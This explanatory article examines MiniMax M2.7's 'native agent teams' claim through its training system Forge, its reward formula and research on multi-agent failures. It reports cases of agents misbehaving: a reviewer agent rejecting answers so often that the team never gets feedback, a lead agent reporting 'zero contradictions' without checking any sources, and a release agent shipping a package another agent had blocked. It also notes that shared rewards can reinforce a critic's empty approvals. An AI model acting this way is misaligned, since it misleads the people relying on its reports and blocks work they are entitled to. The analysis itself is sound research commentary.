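# Agent teams in MiniMax M2.7 and the OpenRoom demonstration

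## What MiniMax announced in March 2026

MiniMax is a Shanghai company that develops language models, video and music generators, and apps for chatting with fictional characters. Researchers from SenseTime, a Chinese computer-vision firm, founded it in December 2021, and its shares began trading in Hong Kong in January 2026. On 18 March 2026 it released M2.7, a language model meant mainly for running agents. An agent is a language model that works towards a goal by repeatedly using tools, such as web search, and reading the results to decide what to do next. In the announcement, MiniMax (2026) wrote that M2.7 had "native Agent Teams". By "native" it meant that the ability to work as one of several cooperating agents was part of the model itself, and that instructions alone could not produce it.

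The announcement also contained a video of an agent team building a product prototype, an open-source demo called OpenRoom, and results from 22 machine-learning competitions. Of the three, MiniMax presented only the video as a demonstration of teamwork.

### M2.7 and its relatives

The M2 series began on 27 October 2025 with M2, which the programmer and blogger Willison (2025) found very promising. M2.1, an update for programming in several languages and for office automation, came out on 23 December, according to TechRepublic's *MiniMax Unveils M2.1 to Bring Multilingual Programming Gains to Open AI Models* (2025). M2.5 followed on 12 February 2026, and M2.7 about five weeks later. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that benchmarks AI hardware, calls M2.7 a point release, meaning an update within a series rather than a new design.

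M2.7 came five weeks after M2.5, and its gains were uneven. MiniMax gives the scores in its technical report, *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026). On a test of writing a whole code repository from a description, the score rose from 26.6 to 39.8. It rose only slightly, from 55.4 to 56.2, on SWE-bench Pro, which tests repairs to professional codebases, and fell from 85.2 to 81.8 on MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge exam. VentureBeat also reported that M2.7 ranked 19th on BridgeBench, a third-party coding test, while M2.5 ranked 12th.

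MiniMax did not release the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up, at launch. VentureBeat read this as a sign that Chinese companies were retreating from open models. But MiniMax published the weights less than four weeks later, as CnTechPost reported in *Chinese AI startup MiniMax open-sources self-evolving M2.7 model* (2026).

M2.7 is no longer MiniMax's best model. M3, which accepts images and video as well as the text that M2.7 reads, reached the model-sharing site Hugging Face on 7 June 2026, according to NVIDIA's *minimaxai / minimax-m3* (2026). A cheaper and faster model, M3.1 Flash, came out on 19 October, according to the company post reproduced in Releasebot's *MiniMax Release Notes* (2026). MiniMax released its current flagship, M4, on 3 December, according to Liu's *MiniMax发布旗舰模型M4* (2026).

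### One agent, then three

Suppose someone wants to organize a dinner for twelve old classmates on a Saturday in June, with two vegetarians and a limit of 40 euros per person. A language model with no tools can suggest restaurants it learned about in training, but some of them will have closed.

An agent can do better. The model writes a request for a web search, and a program runs the search and adds the results to the model's input. The model then picks a bistro and writes a request for its menu. The main courses cost too much, so the model goes back to the search results. After perhaps twenty rounds, it saves a restaurant, a price and a draft invitation in a file, and stops.

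The harness, which MiniMax also calls a scaffold, is the program that runs the searches and passes the results back to the model. It gives the model its tools, memory and instructions, and it runs the loop. According to the technical report, the harness also does several less visible jobs, including deciding which parts of a long history to keep in the model's context and handing pieces of a task to other agents. Much of what looks like the model's skill in an agent demonstration can therefore come from the harness, which makes such demonstrations hard to interpret.

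"Skill" is also a technical term here for a stored set of instructions, sometimes with code, that an agent loads when it meets a particular kind of task. For the dinner, a skill might be a page on how the host likes invitations to read, with a small script for splitting the bill. Latent Space's *MiniMax 2.7* (2026), a newsletter issue from the week of the launch, relays a similar description from the American company Anthropic, whose coding agent uses skills in the form of folders that can hold scripts and data as well as text.

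In an agent team, several agents with different roles work on one task and exchange messages or files. Three agents could plan the same dinner this way. One searches for restaurants, one keeps the guest list and the budget, and one looks for faults in the others' proposals. When the search agent suggests the bistro, the budget agent replies that dinner with wine costs 46 euros a head, and the critic finds that the only vegetarian dish on the menu is a starter. The search agent then looks for another restaurant.

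M2.7 can fill all three roles by running three times, with different instructions and a separate history each time. The critic therefore reads the proposal without the twenty rounds of searching that led to it. However, the three runs may well share the model's blind spots.

A sub-agent is an agent that another agent starts to do part of a task. The searcher might start one, give it five menus to read, and get back the names of the two restaurants with a proper vegetarian main course. A team can consist of sub-agents, but a sub-agent doesn't need a distinctive role and may exchange messages only with the agent that started it. So a product that "uses sub-agents" may involve very little of the arguing and checking in the bistro example.

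### Why the cost of a token matters

The three-agent dinner uses more computing than the one-agent dinner, and probably more than three times as much if each agent reads as much as the single agent does. Language models read and write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. As it works, an agent rereads its instructions, tool results and earlier steps, though harnesses can store some of the results to reduce the computation. Agents in a team also read each other's messages. If the single agent processes 200,000 tokens and each of the three agents processes as many, the team processes 600,000, plus the messages.

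M2.7 keeps computation per token low by using only 9.8 billion of its 229.9 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) for each token. NVIDIA, whose chips run the model, puts the active share at 4.3%.

The technique is called a mixture of experts. M2.7 has 62 layers, and each contains 256 small networks, the "experts". For every token, a routing step in each layer scores the experts and passes the token to eight of them, while the other 248 do nothing. The parts of the layer that relate the token to earlier text run every time. As a rule of thumb, a model performs about two arithmetic operations per active parameter for each token, so M2.7 needs roughly 20 billion where a model of the same size without experts would need 460 billion. (This leaves out the cost of looking back over a long text, which grows with its length.)

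Using only some of the experts for each token reduces the arithmetic but not the memory needed to hold the model. All 229.9 billion parameters have to be loaded, because the next token may go to different experts. A team of three agents can share one loaded set of parameters at the same time, though each added agent increases the number of tokens to process and needs working memory for its own history.

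In its technical report, MiniMax justifies this design on the grounds that long agent tasks make both training and use expensive. It makes no separate argument about teams, though the same reasoning seems to apply to them more strongly. Latent Space reports a developer's remark about a different small model, GPT-5.4 mini, that cheap and fast sub-agents change what is worth delegating. Having a critic read five menus, for example, would not be worth paying for at a high price per token.

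Some outside evidence suggests that M2.7 was cheap to run. VentureBeat reported that the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave it the same overall score as GLM-5, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu, and that running the full set of tests cost $176 for M2.7 and $547 for GLM-5. The tests did not involve teams of agents, so these results help indicate whether a team of M2.7 agents is affordable, but not whether it would do better than one good agent.

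MiniMax has since moved to much larger models. MiniMax says M4 has 2.74 trillion parameters, with 66 billion active per token. That is nearly seven times as many active parameters as M2.7, though the share of parameters that are active has fallen to about 2.4%.

### The video, OpenRoom and the competitions

MiniMax's announcement, "Early Echoes of Self-Evolution", focused less on teamwork than on self-evolution, the company's term for a model doing part of the work of improving itself and its harness. The longest account describes an agent that helps MiniMax's researchers with reinforcement learning, training in which a model tries tasks and is adjusted towards behaviour that scores well. The agent launches experiments, reads logs and fixes code, and MiniMax said it handles 30% to 50% of the workflow. In another trial, M2.7 spent more than 100 rounds revising a scaffold for programming tasks,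 keeping changes that helped and undoing the rest. The company reported a 30% improvement on its internal tests.

MiniMax tested M2.7 on 22 competitions from MLE Bench Lite, a selection of past machine-learning contests that OpenAI released as a test. It presented this as an early trial of self-improvement without human help. After each round, a simple harness had the agent write notes and criticise its own result, then use both in the next attempt. M2.7 earned medals at an average rate of 66.6% over three runs. MiniMax wrote of "the agent" in the singular throughout, and its technical report described M2.7 as working "as an independent ML engineer". Nothing in the announcement or the technical report suggests a second agent with its own role.

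The prototype video comes later, under the heading of professional software engineering, and there MiniMax did claim teamwork. It listed four things a model must do to work in a team, such as keeping to its role and challenging teammates, and then showed a setup that it said it used internally to develop product prototypes. MiniMax gave no score with the video and did not compare the setup with a single agent doing the same job.

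The announcement covers OpenRoom under entertainment. MiniMax had noticed that people who gave their personal agents a persona began to treat them like friends, and it had trained M2.7 to stay in character more consistently. OpenRoom was a preliminary demo of what this made possible. The user talks to a character in a graphical space in the web browser, and the character can act on what is there. MiniMax already had experience running character apps. It said AI had written most of the demo's code, but the announcement does not say that an agent team built OpenRoom or describe the characters as a team.

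MiniMax did not present the competitions or OpenRoom as agent teams. The model card published with the weights also separates Agent Teams, which it covers in the passage on software engineering, from OpenRoom, which it covers under entertainment.

Still, MiniMax's wording made the mix-up easier. Near the top of the announcement, the company wrote that M2.7 builds harnesses and completes elaborate tasks using "Agent Teams, complex Skills, and dynamic tool search". The next sentence begins "For example" but describes the model updating its memory and building skills during its own development, which is self-improvement and involves no team. The account of the research agent also mentions collaboration, but the collaborators are groups of human researchers.

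Some summaries then combined MiniMax's claims. VentureBeat asked whether businesses were ready for "native agent teams capable of end-to-end full project delivery", but MiniMax had made the claim about delivering full projects separately and had supported it with M2.7's score on a coding test. *MiniMax releases M2.7* (van Weelie, 2026) gave the model's three target areas as software engineering, office work and multi-agent coordination, although the third area in MiniMax's own list was character and emotional intelligence. Aigazine recast OpenRoom as an environment for developers who build agentic systems. In its April report on the open weights, CnTechPost described the model as "equipped with" OpenRoom, as if the demo were a component of M2.7.

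Most of these errors come from how the articles arranged the material. Neither VentureBeat nor van Weelie wrote that an agent team had entered the competitions. Latent Space, by contrast, listed Agent Teams and OpenRoom separately, and The Decoder's *Chinese AI model MiniMax M2.7 reportedly helped develop itself* covered the competitions and OpenRoom without mentioning agent teams.

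## What "native agent teams" means and how it was shown

In a short passage of the announcement, MiniMax wrote that teamwork requires a model to have role boundaries, adversarial reasoning, protocol adherence and behavioural differentiation. It added that these "cannot be achieved through prompting alone" and have to become part of the model. Prompting means giving a model instructions in its input, such as "You are the critic", without changing its parameters.

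MiniMax did not define the four terms, but it wrote that the model must hold on to its role, challenge its teammates' "logical and ethical blind spots", and make its own decisions within complex state machines. (A state machine is a set of stages with fixed rules for moving between them, such as draft, review and approval.) These requirements roughly match the first three terms. MiniMax did not explain differentiation, but it presumably means that several agents running on one model should not all think and act alike.

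Cemri and colleagues had described such failures in 2025 in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, a study of agent teams at work. It covered more than 1,600 transcripts from seven software frameworks, according to Maliha, Pramanik and Jha (2026), in *ATC*. To label failures at that scale, Cemri and colleagues used a language model whose judgements they had first validated. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) lists their three groups of failures as faults in the design of the system, misalignment between agents, and gaps in checking the work. Cemri and colleagues concluded that the failures would need fairly complex solutions. The models in that study are now well out of date, but researchers were still finding the same kinds of failure in late 2026.

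### Role boundaries

An agent respects role boundaries if it does its own job and leaves the others' jobs alone. In the team planning the classmates' dinner, the critic's only job is to find faults. Suppose the searcher writes, "I suggest the Greek place, 38 euros a head," and the critic answers, "Good choice! I've drafted the invitation and will book for twelve." The reply is friendly and even useful, but nobody has checked whether the two vegetarians can eat there.

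*Echoing* (Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues, 2025) studied an extreme version, in which an agent adopts its partner's role. Pairs of agents, one a customer and one a seller, negotiated over hotel rooms, cars and supplies. In one conversation the customer's agent began proposing packages as if it worked for the hotel, and the hotel's agent accepted one. Across more than 2,500 conversations, the rate of such role switches ranged from 5% to 70%, depending on the model and the setting. The switches began at the eighth turn on average. Models that reasoned before answering switched roles only slightly less often than those that did not (33% against 38%).

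About 93% of the conversations ended in a deal, so counting only completed deals would have missed the problem. But these were pairs with competing interests, not teams, and the models date from 2024 and 2025. When the researchers tried a doctor and a patient instead, most models did not swap roles at all, perhaps because one side clearly has the authority.

Maliha and colleagues looked at actual teams, with ten or twelve agents in roles such as planner, verifier and executor. They compared role prompts alone with the same prompts plus a program that checks each message before the other agents see it. The program turns the message into a list of numbers and computes a "role-drift energy":

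E = αD_out + βD_leak + γD_ling + δD_logic

Here D_out measures how far the message lies from the agent's own role, and D_leak how far it reaches into other agents' roles. D_ling adds up kinds of speech the role does not allow, such as a verifier giving orders, and D_logic counts broken rules. The Greek letters are weights, set to 1, 1, 0.5 and 0.75 in a pilot. Messages that kept to the role averaged 0.36 in that pilot, and messages that drifted averaged 1.47. If a message drifts, a model rewrites it and the program checks it again.

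Maliha and colleagues tested agent teams on office workflows. With role prompts alone, they counted 72.6% of turns as consistent with the agent's role in a ten-agent team running on one model, and 67.4% in a twelve-agent team that mixed at least five model families. With the added check, these figures rose to 91.8% and 93.5%, and the larger team's task completion rose from 59.2% to 76.4%. The consistency score is a little odd because the researchers also report it for a single agent, which has no teammates whose jobs it could take over. The gain in completed tasks doesn't depend on that score and is the better reason to think that drift matters.

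### Adversarial reasoning

Adversarial reasoning means looking for faults in a teammate's work without waiting for someone to point them out. Suppose the searcher writes, "The bistro's website confirms a table for twelve on Saturday." The critic fails to reason adversarially if it replies, "Great, the table is confirmed, so that's settled," without opening the page in its browser. The page would have shown that the bistro takes large groups only on Sundays.

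Current models seem to fail in this way. In *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026) examined more than 2,500 runs with models that included Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, both newer than M2.7. They found no run in which an agent fetched a document again or repeated a query to test another agent's factual claim, though some agents reran calculations. In one run, the lead agent accepted website text that another agent had quoted and reported "Four distinct outlets, zero contradictions" without opening any of the websites.

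The agents in these runs worked for different people or organizations, so they arguably had more reason to be suspicious than teammates would. The researchers relied partly on automatic tagging of the transcripts, so they may have missed a check, but they are unlikely to have missed many.

An agent may also give up an objection that was right. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* describes a forecasting case in which agents criticized each other's estimates and a correct minority view disappeared under pressure to agree. In another case, agents working in sequence arrived at a confident probability because the later ones never checked whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence. These two cases don't show how often either failure happens.

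Too much criticism can also do harm. In *Beyond Division of Labor*, Yang, Thakur and colleagues (2026) gave competition mathematics problems to teams of a Planner, an Executor and a Reviewer. When the Reviewer approved an answer, the team submitted it to an evaluator that had the solution and gave a hint if the answer was wrong. Each team had six rounds. With the model gemma-4 in all three roles, the team got 316 of 1,600 problems wrong at first. For 84 of those, the Reviewer never approved an answer, so the team never received a hint.

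The researchers then kept the prompts but submitted the team's answer in every round, whether or not the Reviewer approved it. On a sample of 400 problems, the team corrected 61% of its wrong first answers, up from 20%. This was one run with one model, and most real tasks have no evaluator that knows the answer. A strict reviewer makes more sense where a wrong submission does more harm. But a model trained to challenge its teammates would also have to learn when to stop challenging them.

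### Protocol adherence

A team needs an agreed procedure for who writes what, in what format and order. In the dinner team, for example, the searcher might have to save each proposal in a file with a price field, and no agent might be allowed to write to the guests until the budget agent approves. If the searcher instead posts, "Found one, around 35 a head I think. Invitations are out!", the program that passes prices to the budget agent has no file to read, and twelve people have been invited to a restaurant that nobody approved.

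The missing file is a format error, which used to be a leading cause of failure. *MASLab* (2025) reports results for AgentVerse, a system for running agent teams, using Qwen-2.5-14B, a small and now old model. On a set of mathematics problems, 57% of the team's failures came from output in the wrong format and 43% from wrong answers.

Newer models still make such errors when the format is strict. In one version of their experiment, Yang and colleagues made each agent fill in a fixed form to enforce its role. For example, the Planner's form had no field for a final answer. Depending on the model, between 8% and 17% of these runs never finished because agents kept sending messages that broke the form's rules. Under ordinary prompts, at most 2.5% never finished.

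The premature invitation is a different kind of failure, which a correct format would not have prevented. In the runs with agents from different organizations, Shekkizhar and colleagues found that lead agents often submitted the final result before the agents they had asked for help had replied. This happened more often in larger groups. In one software task, a security agent marked a malicious package as blocked, but the release agent shipped it anyway. The block was only a message, and a harness that refused to release blocked packages would have prevented the mistake with any model.

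MiniMax gives one figure that bears on this demand, from MM Claw, its own test of everyday agent tasks. It reported that M2.7 complied with skills 97% of the time while working with 40 complex skills, each longer than 2,000 tokens. That suggests the model is good at following long instructions. But an agent following its own stored instructions does not have to wait for anyone's approval, so the figure is little evidence of how well M2.7 follows procedures that several agents share.

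### Behavioural differentiation

When one model plays every role, the agents may turn out to be near copies of each other. Suppose the organizer asks all three dinner agents for the weakest point in the plan. The searcher writes, "The bistro may be noisy." The budget agent writes, "Noise could be an issue at the bistro," and the critic agrees that noise is the main risk. The organizer has received something close to one opinion three times, and no agent has mentioned that the wine takes the bill over the limit.

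Yang and colleagues tested how much of the difference between agents comes from the prompt. They ran their teams once with role prompts and once with a single generic prompt that told all three agents only to continue the work together. They then counted the first rounds in which every agent gave its own final answer, which meant that none was really planning or reviewing. This happened in at most 12% of first rounds with role prompts, depending on the model, and in about 85% or more with the generic prompt.

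Most of the change came from the Planner, which the role prompt had forbidden from stating an answer. The generic prompt also asked every agent for its current answer, which probably exaggerates the contrast between the two prompts. But the result shows that an instruction can produce a visible division of labour in a general model.

This division of labour did not improve the first answers. They were equally accurate with and without roles for gemma-4, and slightly more accurate without roles for another model, gpt-oss-120b. The gemma-4 team without roles later corrected 61% of its wrong first answers, while the team with roles corrected 22%. The stricter Reviewer seems to explain a good part of this gap, because the researchers found almost no difference between teams that had received the same number of verdicts from the evaluator, though this comparison was coarse. Dividing agents into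 roles is therefore not obviously valuable in itself, at least for problems that any one of them could solve alone.

Other evidence on differentiation is mixed. Yang and colleagues cite one 2026 study in which role labels failed to make agents specialize, and another in which agents began to behave differently from one another without assigned roles.

### The prototype-team video

In the one sentence that introduces the video, MiniMax wrote that the setup contains "a minimal organization" for building product prototypes. The caption calls the video a demo of multi-agent collaboration.

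The written announcement does not name the roles, describe the order of work or identify the product the team built. It also omits how many agents took part, what instructions and tools they had, how long the run took and whether a person stepped in. MiniMax does not say whether the video shows a typical run or the best of many. The model card on Hugging Face adds only that M2.7 has a "stable role identity", and none of the scores it lists measures teamwork.

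"Minimal organization" suggests something like a tiny company, perhaps with one agent that sets requirements, one that builds and one that tests, though this is a guess. MiniMax's later team software has named roles (Leader, Worker and Verifier), but MiniMax did not mention them in the announcement, and it would be a mistake to assume the agents in the video had them.

Even a full description would not settle the main claim, that special training made M2.7 able to fill the roles. A successful run shows that the model can fill them at least once, but a general model with good prompts might have produced much the same video.

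### Prompting, training and the harness

MiniMax claims that prompting alone is not enough, and that the abilities must therefore be trained into the model. There is much better evidence for the first claim than for the second.

In the hotel and car negotiations, Shekkizhar and colleagues tried three strengths of role prompt. The strongest told the customer's agent that it represented only the customer and was not responsible for the hotel's revenue. Gemini 2.5 Flash still adopted its partner's role in 64% to 73% of conversations across the three prompts. GPT-5 did so in 2% to 10%, depending on what the agents were negotiating over. Since the setup was the same, a difference this large must come mostly from the models themselves, probably from their training.

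There are also plausible reasons why prompts would fall short. Maliha and colleagues point out that the role prompt stays fixed while the shared conversation grows, so other agents' planning and checking make up a growing share of what each agent reads. Shekkizhar and colleagues suggest that models may be too accommodating towards other agents because companies train them mainly to talk to people. If so, further training seems a sensible way to correct the problem.

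However, people have also built working teams by prompting general models. Role prompts divided the work in the mathematics experiment, and the twelve-agent team with only role prompts completed 59% of its office tasks. MiniMax itself had such a system before M2.7. The *MiniMax Agent* entry in the AI Agent Index, a catalogue of agent products, dates the product's release to 2025 and quotes MiniMax's description of it as "supported by a multi-agent system".

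MiniMax could fairly reply that these teams are unreliable and that it meant reliable teamwork. The claim would then depend on how reliable a team has to be, and MiniMax has not set a standard. Some of the "general" models may also have been trained on teamwork without their developers mentioning it.

The second claim does not account for the harness. When Shekkizhar and colleagues required each message to state the agent's role in a separate field, role swaps fell to about 9% in the GPT and Claude models they tested. Maliha and colleagues' message check also works without changing the model. Neither method eliminated the problem, but both achieved much that prompts alone had not.

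MiniMax's later work also suggests this. In a post about its team software, MiniMax wrote that "role-playing is not the same as role specialization", and that real specialization needs different tools, context, memory and skills, all of which come from the harness. It also described the software as "driven by deterministic code rather than vibes". Perhaps MiniMax now believes that a trained model inside a strict harness works best, which may well be true, but that is a weaker position than saying the abilities must be native.

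### An experiment that would decide it

MiniMax could test its claim by training two copies of M2.7 in Forge, its reinforcement learning system for agent tasks. One copy would train in teams, and the other would get the same amount of training on single-agent tasks. Both would then attempt the same team tasks with the same harness, role prompts, tools and token budget.

The tasks would have to test each of the four abilities. Conversations should run well past the eighth turn, where role swaps tended to begin. The testers could plant false claims in some messages and count how many the critic catches. They could also count how often it objects to correct messages, since an agent that rejects everything would otherwise get a perfect score. They could count skipped approvals and badly formatted messages, and check whether agents meant to work independently keep making the same mistakes.

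Because MiniMax wrote "cannot", the testers would have to give the copy without team training the best prompts they can write, since a loss with a mediocre prompt would prove little. If it then matches the team-trained copy, MiniMax is wrong about prompting. If it catches up only after the testers add checks in the harness, MiniMax is right that prompts are not enough but wrong that the model has to change.

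The testers would also need to give both copies the same information, which is easy to get wrong. In one version of the mathematics experiment, Yang and colleagues deliberately left the evaluator's feedback out of the generic prompt. The gemma-4 team without roles then corrected 5% of its wrong first answers, compared with 22% for the team with roles, which made the roles look valuable. With the feedback restored, the team without roles corrected 61%.

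MiniMax's announcement contains no comparison of this kind, and outsiders can't make one because they don't have a copy of M2.7 without the team training. They could run M2.5 and M2.7 in the same harness to see whether the newer model works better in a team. But the two models differ in many ways besides any team training, so a better result from M2.7 couldn't be attributed to that training.

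## How training can teach a model to work with other agents

If teamwork is built into M2.7, as MiniMax claims, the model must have learned it in training. *The MiniMax-M2 Series*, published in May 2026, is the company's fullest account of that training, and much of it concerns Forge, its reinforcement learning system. Forge could train a model for teamwork, but MiniMax does not say whether or how it used Forge to train M2.7 in teams.

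### The model and its environment

Reinforcement learning needs a boundary between what is being trained and the environment it acts on. MiniMax draws this boundary very close to the model. At each step, the model receives a state, which is everything in its context, including the task, the history and the results from tools. Its action is one complete reply, which may contain reasoning, a request to use a tool, a request to shorten the context, a message to a sub-agent, or several of these.

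Everything that happens after the reply belongs to the environment. The harness carries out the requests, collects the results and puts together the next state:

next state = f(state, reply, result)

Here f is whatever rule the harness follows. It may append the result to the history, or it may delete or rewrite most of what came before, and the model doesn't need to be told which.

Suppose the agent planning the classmates' dinner writes, "Read these five menus and tell me which places have a proper vegetarian main course." That message is part of the agent's action. The harness then starts a sub-agent, which reads the menus and returns the names of two restaurants. For the agent that asked, the sub-agent's work is part of the environment, as a web search would be.

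Context management is also part of the environment, although the model can trigger it. Harnesses shorten long histories to keep a model focused. According to MiniMax's *Forge* (2026), a February post about the training of M2.5, a model performs worse if this happens only once it is in use, because the shortened contexts are unlike any it was trained on. MiniMax therefore had the harness shorten contexts during training too.

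The same reasoning could support training in teams. If a model had been trained only on working alone, its context would fill with other agents' plans and objections for the first time when someone put it in a team. MiniMax doesn't make this argument about teams, but it is a better reason for training teamwork into a model than any in the M2.7 announcement.

### One training run

Take a programming task of the kind MiniMax collects from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The task is to fix a bug, and it comes with tests that fail until someone fixes it. A training run would go roughly like this:

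1. The agent's harness puts the bug report and its instructions into a context and sends it to the Gateway Server, which passes requests between agents and the model.
2. The Gateway forwards the request to the Rollout Engine, which runs the current version of the model and returns its reply.
3. The harness carries out the reply, for example by opening a file or starting a sub-agent, and sends the new context to the Gateway. This repeats until the agent stops.
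4. The Data Pool stores the states, replies and results. A full record of one attempt is called a trajectory.
5. The tests run on the repaired code, and the outcome becomes part of the reward.
6. The Train Engine takes finished trajectories from the Data Pool, adjusts the model's parameters and sends the new version to the Rollout Engine.

Each training example pairs a state with a reply, but the reward can depend on how the whole task turned out. For each reply, Forge adds up the rewards from that step to the end of the task and subtracts a baseline. The result, called the advantage, determines whether training makes the reply more or less likely.

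Suppose the model tries to fix the bug four times, two attempts pass the tests, and the only reward is 1 for passing. MiniMax does not specify how it computes the baseline, but a common choice is the average score for the task, here 0.5. Every reply in the two successful attempts has an advantage of +0.5, and every reply in the failed ones has −0.5. Training makes replies from the successful attempts more likely and replies from the failed ones less likely.

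MiniMax's training algorithm, CISPO, also limits the weight of any one token. The model may change between producing a trajectory and the Train Engine using it. CISPO therefore weights each token by its probability under the new model divided by its probability under the old one, up to a cap. For example, if a token's probability rose from 0.2 to 0.3, the ratio would be 1.5, but a cap of 1.2 (an invented figure) would limit its weight to 1.2.

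Agent tasks can take seconds or hours. If the Train Engine always took whichever attempts finished first, it would learn from short, easy tasks at the start and hard ones later, which could make training unstable. Forge instead lets it take finished attempts only from a window covering the oldest part of the queue. With 1,000 attempts and MiniMax's example setting of 30%, it could take any finished attempt among the first 300, but not number 301 until the window moved. This probably matters more for teams, since a team's attempt may take as long as its slowest member.

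### White-box and black-box agents

Forge can train two kinds of agent, which differ in how much of the harness Forge can access. Forge can access a white-box agent's rules for managing context. For instance, if the harness replaces old search results with a summary every 20 rounds, Forge carries out that rule itself and can rebuild the exact context the model had at each step. MiniMax considers this approach especially effective when the rules are clear.

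A black-box agent only sends its requests to the Gateway. Forge records the context in each request and the model's reply, without knowing how the harness produced that context. MiniMax trained on OpenCode, a coding agent, entirely in this way. The main advantage is that MiniMax can train with a harness without rewriting it. MiniMax noticed that a model's performance often varied greatly between harnesses, so it trained on hundreds of kinds of harness to make the model less dependent on any one of them.

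Forge could also treat an agent team as a black box. If the searcher, the budget agent and the critic all ran on the model in training, each of their requests would pass through the Gateway with its own instructions and history. Forge could turn every reply into a training example without information about which agent made the request or what that agent does.

That makes it easy to connect a team to Forge, but harder to give each member the right credit. Suppose the budget agent discovers that the wine takes the bill over the limit, the critic approves everything without reading it, and the final plan is good. If all three agents share the reward for the result, training encourages the critic's empty approval as well as the budget agent's useful discovery. Over many attempts this should partly even out, because useful actions turn up more often in the successful ones. But it could take very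 many attempts, especially when most plans would have been fine without a critic.

### What the reward encourages

MiniMax doesn't rely on the final result alone. In *The MiniMax-M2 Series*, it gives the reward at each step as

r = α·r_process + β·r_speed + r_perf

The last term, r_perf, measures how well the agent did the task. The process term rewards or penalizes the agent's behaviour during the task. MiniMax's examples are penalties for mixing languages and badly formatting tool requests, and rewards for well-structured reasoning. The weights α and β set how much the first two terms count, but MiniMax does not publish their values.

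The speed term compares the time the agent took with a reference time:

r_speed = h(T_completion / T_baseline)

The function h falls as the ratio rises, so faster work receives a higher reward. MiniMax included this term because two agents can reach the same correct result at very different speeds, depending partly on whether they run tools in parallel and how long their sub-agents take.

Suppose a task has three parts that take ten minutes each. One agent doing them in sequence needs 30 minutes. If it starts three sub-agents at once, it needs ten minutes for the parts and perhaps two more to give instructions and combine the results. With 30 minutes as the reference time, the ratio is 30/30 = 1 for the agent working alone and 12/30 = 0.4 with sub-agents.

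MiniMax doesn't publish h either, so this example assumes that h(x) = 1 − x and β is 0.2. Working in sequence then earns a speed reward of 0, and working in parallel earns 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12. If both approaches are equally likely to succeed, training will push the model towards working in parallel. But splitting a task among agents is only one way to do that. An agent that ran three slow tools at once and finished in 12 minutes would earn the same 0.12 without any sub-agents.

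If a critic then spends six more minutes checking the combined result, the task takes 18 minutes, the ratio rises to 0.6, and the speed reward falls by 0.04 to 0.08. If success earns a reward of 1, the check raises the expected total reward only if it increases the chance of success by more than 4 percentage points. A critic that corrects half of the wrong results adds 15 points when 30% of unchecked results are wrong, so training should favour the check. The gain is only 2.5 points when 5% are wrong, and training should then discourage it.

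This is arguably sensible, since checking everything would waste time. It also means that the reward can teach a model to challenge its teammates only indirectly, when doing so leads to better results. None of the reward terms MiniMax describes directly rewards a good objection.

The incentive to keep a role is weaker still. If the critic stops criticizing and drafts the invitation, and the dinner turns out well in 12 minutes, the team gets the same reward as if every agent had done its own job. Three agents that give the same answer also lose no reward if the answer is right. The penalty for badly formatted tool requests encourages agents to follow one part of a protocol, but waiting for a teammate's approval takes time, which lowers the speed reward.

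The published reward therefore directly encourages only a small part of one of the four abilities MiniMax said teamwork requires. MiniMax may have used other process rewards, since it presents the ones it lists as examples. A penalty for an agent that steps outside its role would fit easily into the formula.

### The missing account of team training

The text of the technical report never uses the name Agent Teams, though the passages on Forge come closest to describing it. MiniMax lists "complex multi-agent systems" among the designs Forge should support, and hierarchical multi-agent systems among the black-box agents Forge can train. MiniMax doesn't say how many, if any, of the hundreds of harnesses it used contained more than one agent.

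Forge also supported teams before M2.7. In its February post, about five weeks before the M2.7 launch, MiniMax listed "Multi-Agent architectures" among the black boxes Forge could handle. If M2.7 was better at teamwork than M2.5, something else must have changed, such as the tasks or the rewards.

MiniMax's account of its training data doesn't explain how M2.7 learned to work with other agents. It describes in some detail how MiniMax built tasks for coding, web research, office work, spreadsheets and slides. MiniMax also trained the model to stay in character, but in role-play with users rather than with other agents. During reinforcement learning, it mixed tasks from four areas, which it calls reasoning, coding, agent and general. Teamwork is not a separate area.

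Some of the tasks could still help a model work in a team. In code review tasks, the model reads a proposed change and looks for defects. In others, it writes a test that fails on faulty code and passes once the fault is fixed. Both teach the model to find faults in someone else's work, which is most of a critic's job. But the model does these tasks alone, and the author of the code never disputes its findings.

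MiniMax also used a second agent to judge applications that the model built. This verifier started each application, clicked through it and looked at the design, and MiniMax used its verdicts to decide which attempts to keep as training data. This resembles a builder and a tester working together, but MiniMax doesn't describe the model receiving the verifier's feedback and responding to it.

An ability could become native in MiniMax's sense through a technique called prompt distillation. To produce examples of application development, MiniMax gave the model long instructions written by experts, which included advice to plan before coding and to avoid overused colour gradients. It then removed parts of these instructions from the examples before training on them, so the model learned to follow the advice without being given it.

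MiniMax could do the same with roles. It could have a model play the critic with two pages of instructions, then train the model on those replies with the instructions cut to "You are the critic". There is no evidence that MiniMax did this for M2.7. If it did, a prompt would have produced the behaviour first, which would weaken the claim that prompting cannot produce teamwork. Training would have let the model do the same with a shorter prompt, and perhaps more reliably.

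MiniMax may well have run agent teams through Forge and rewarded them for good applications. This is an inference from the announcement and the technical report. MiniMax had an internal team that built prototypes, Forge could train such a team as a black box, and the verifier could score the finished product. MiniMax might instead have trained M2.7 on transcripts of successful teams, or found that ordinary agent training carried over to teamwork and described the result as native.

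Comparing copies of M2.7 trained with and without teams would help show which of these is right. MiniMax ran such tests, called ablations, on other parts of the M2 series. In one, it removed the model's earlier reasoning from the context, and scores fell across its agent tests, most on long research and programming tasks. MiniMax published no such comparison for team training. The technical report compares M2.7 with other models on 23 benchmarks, none of which tests teamwork.

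### Kimi K2.5 and the training of a manager

Moonshot AI, a competitor also based in China, published more than MiniMax about how it trained a model to direct other agents. Its Kimi K2.5 model, released in early 2026, has a feature called Agent Swarm, in which a main agent, the orchestrator, divides a task and starts sub-agents to work on the parts in parallel. The Decoder reported that the orchestrator could assign up to 100 sub-tasks at once and give sub-agents roles such as physics researcher or fact-checker.

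Moonshot's method, Parallel-Agent Reinforcement Learning (PARL), trains only the orchestrator. The sub-agents' parameters stay fixed, and their answers count as part of the environment.

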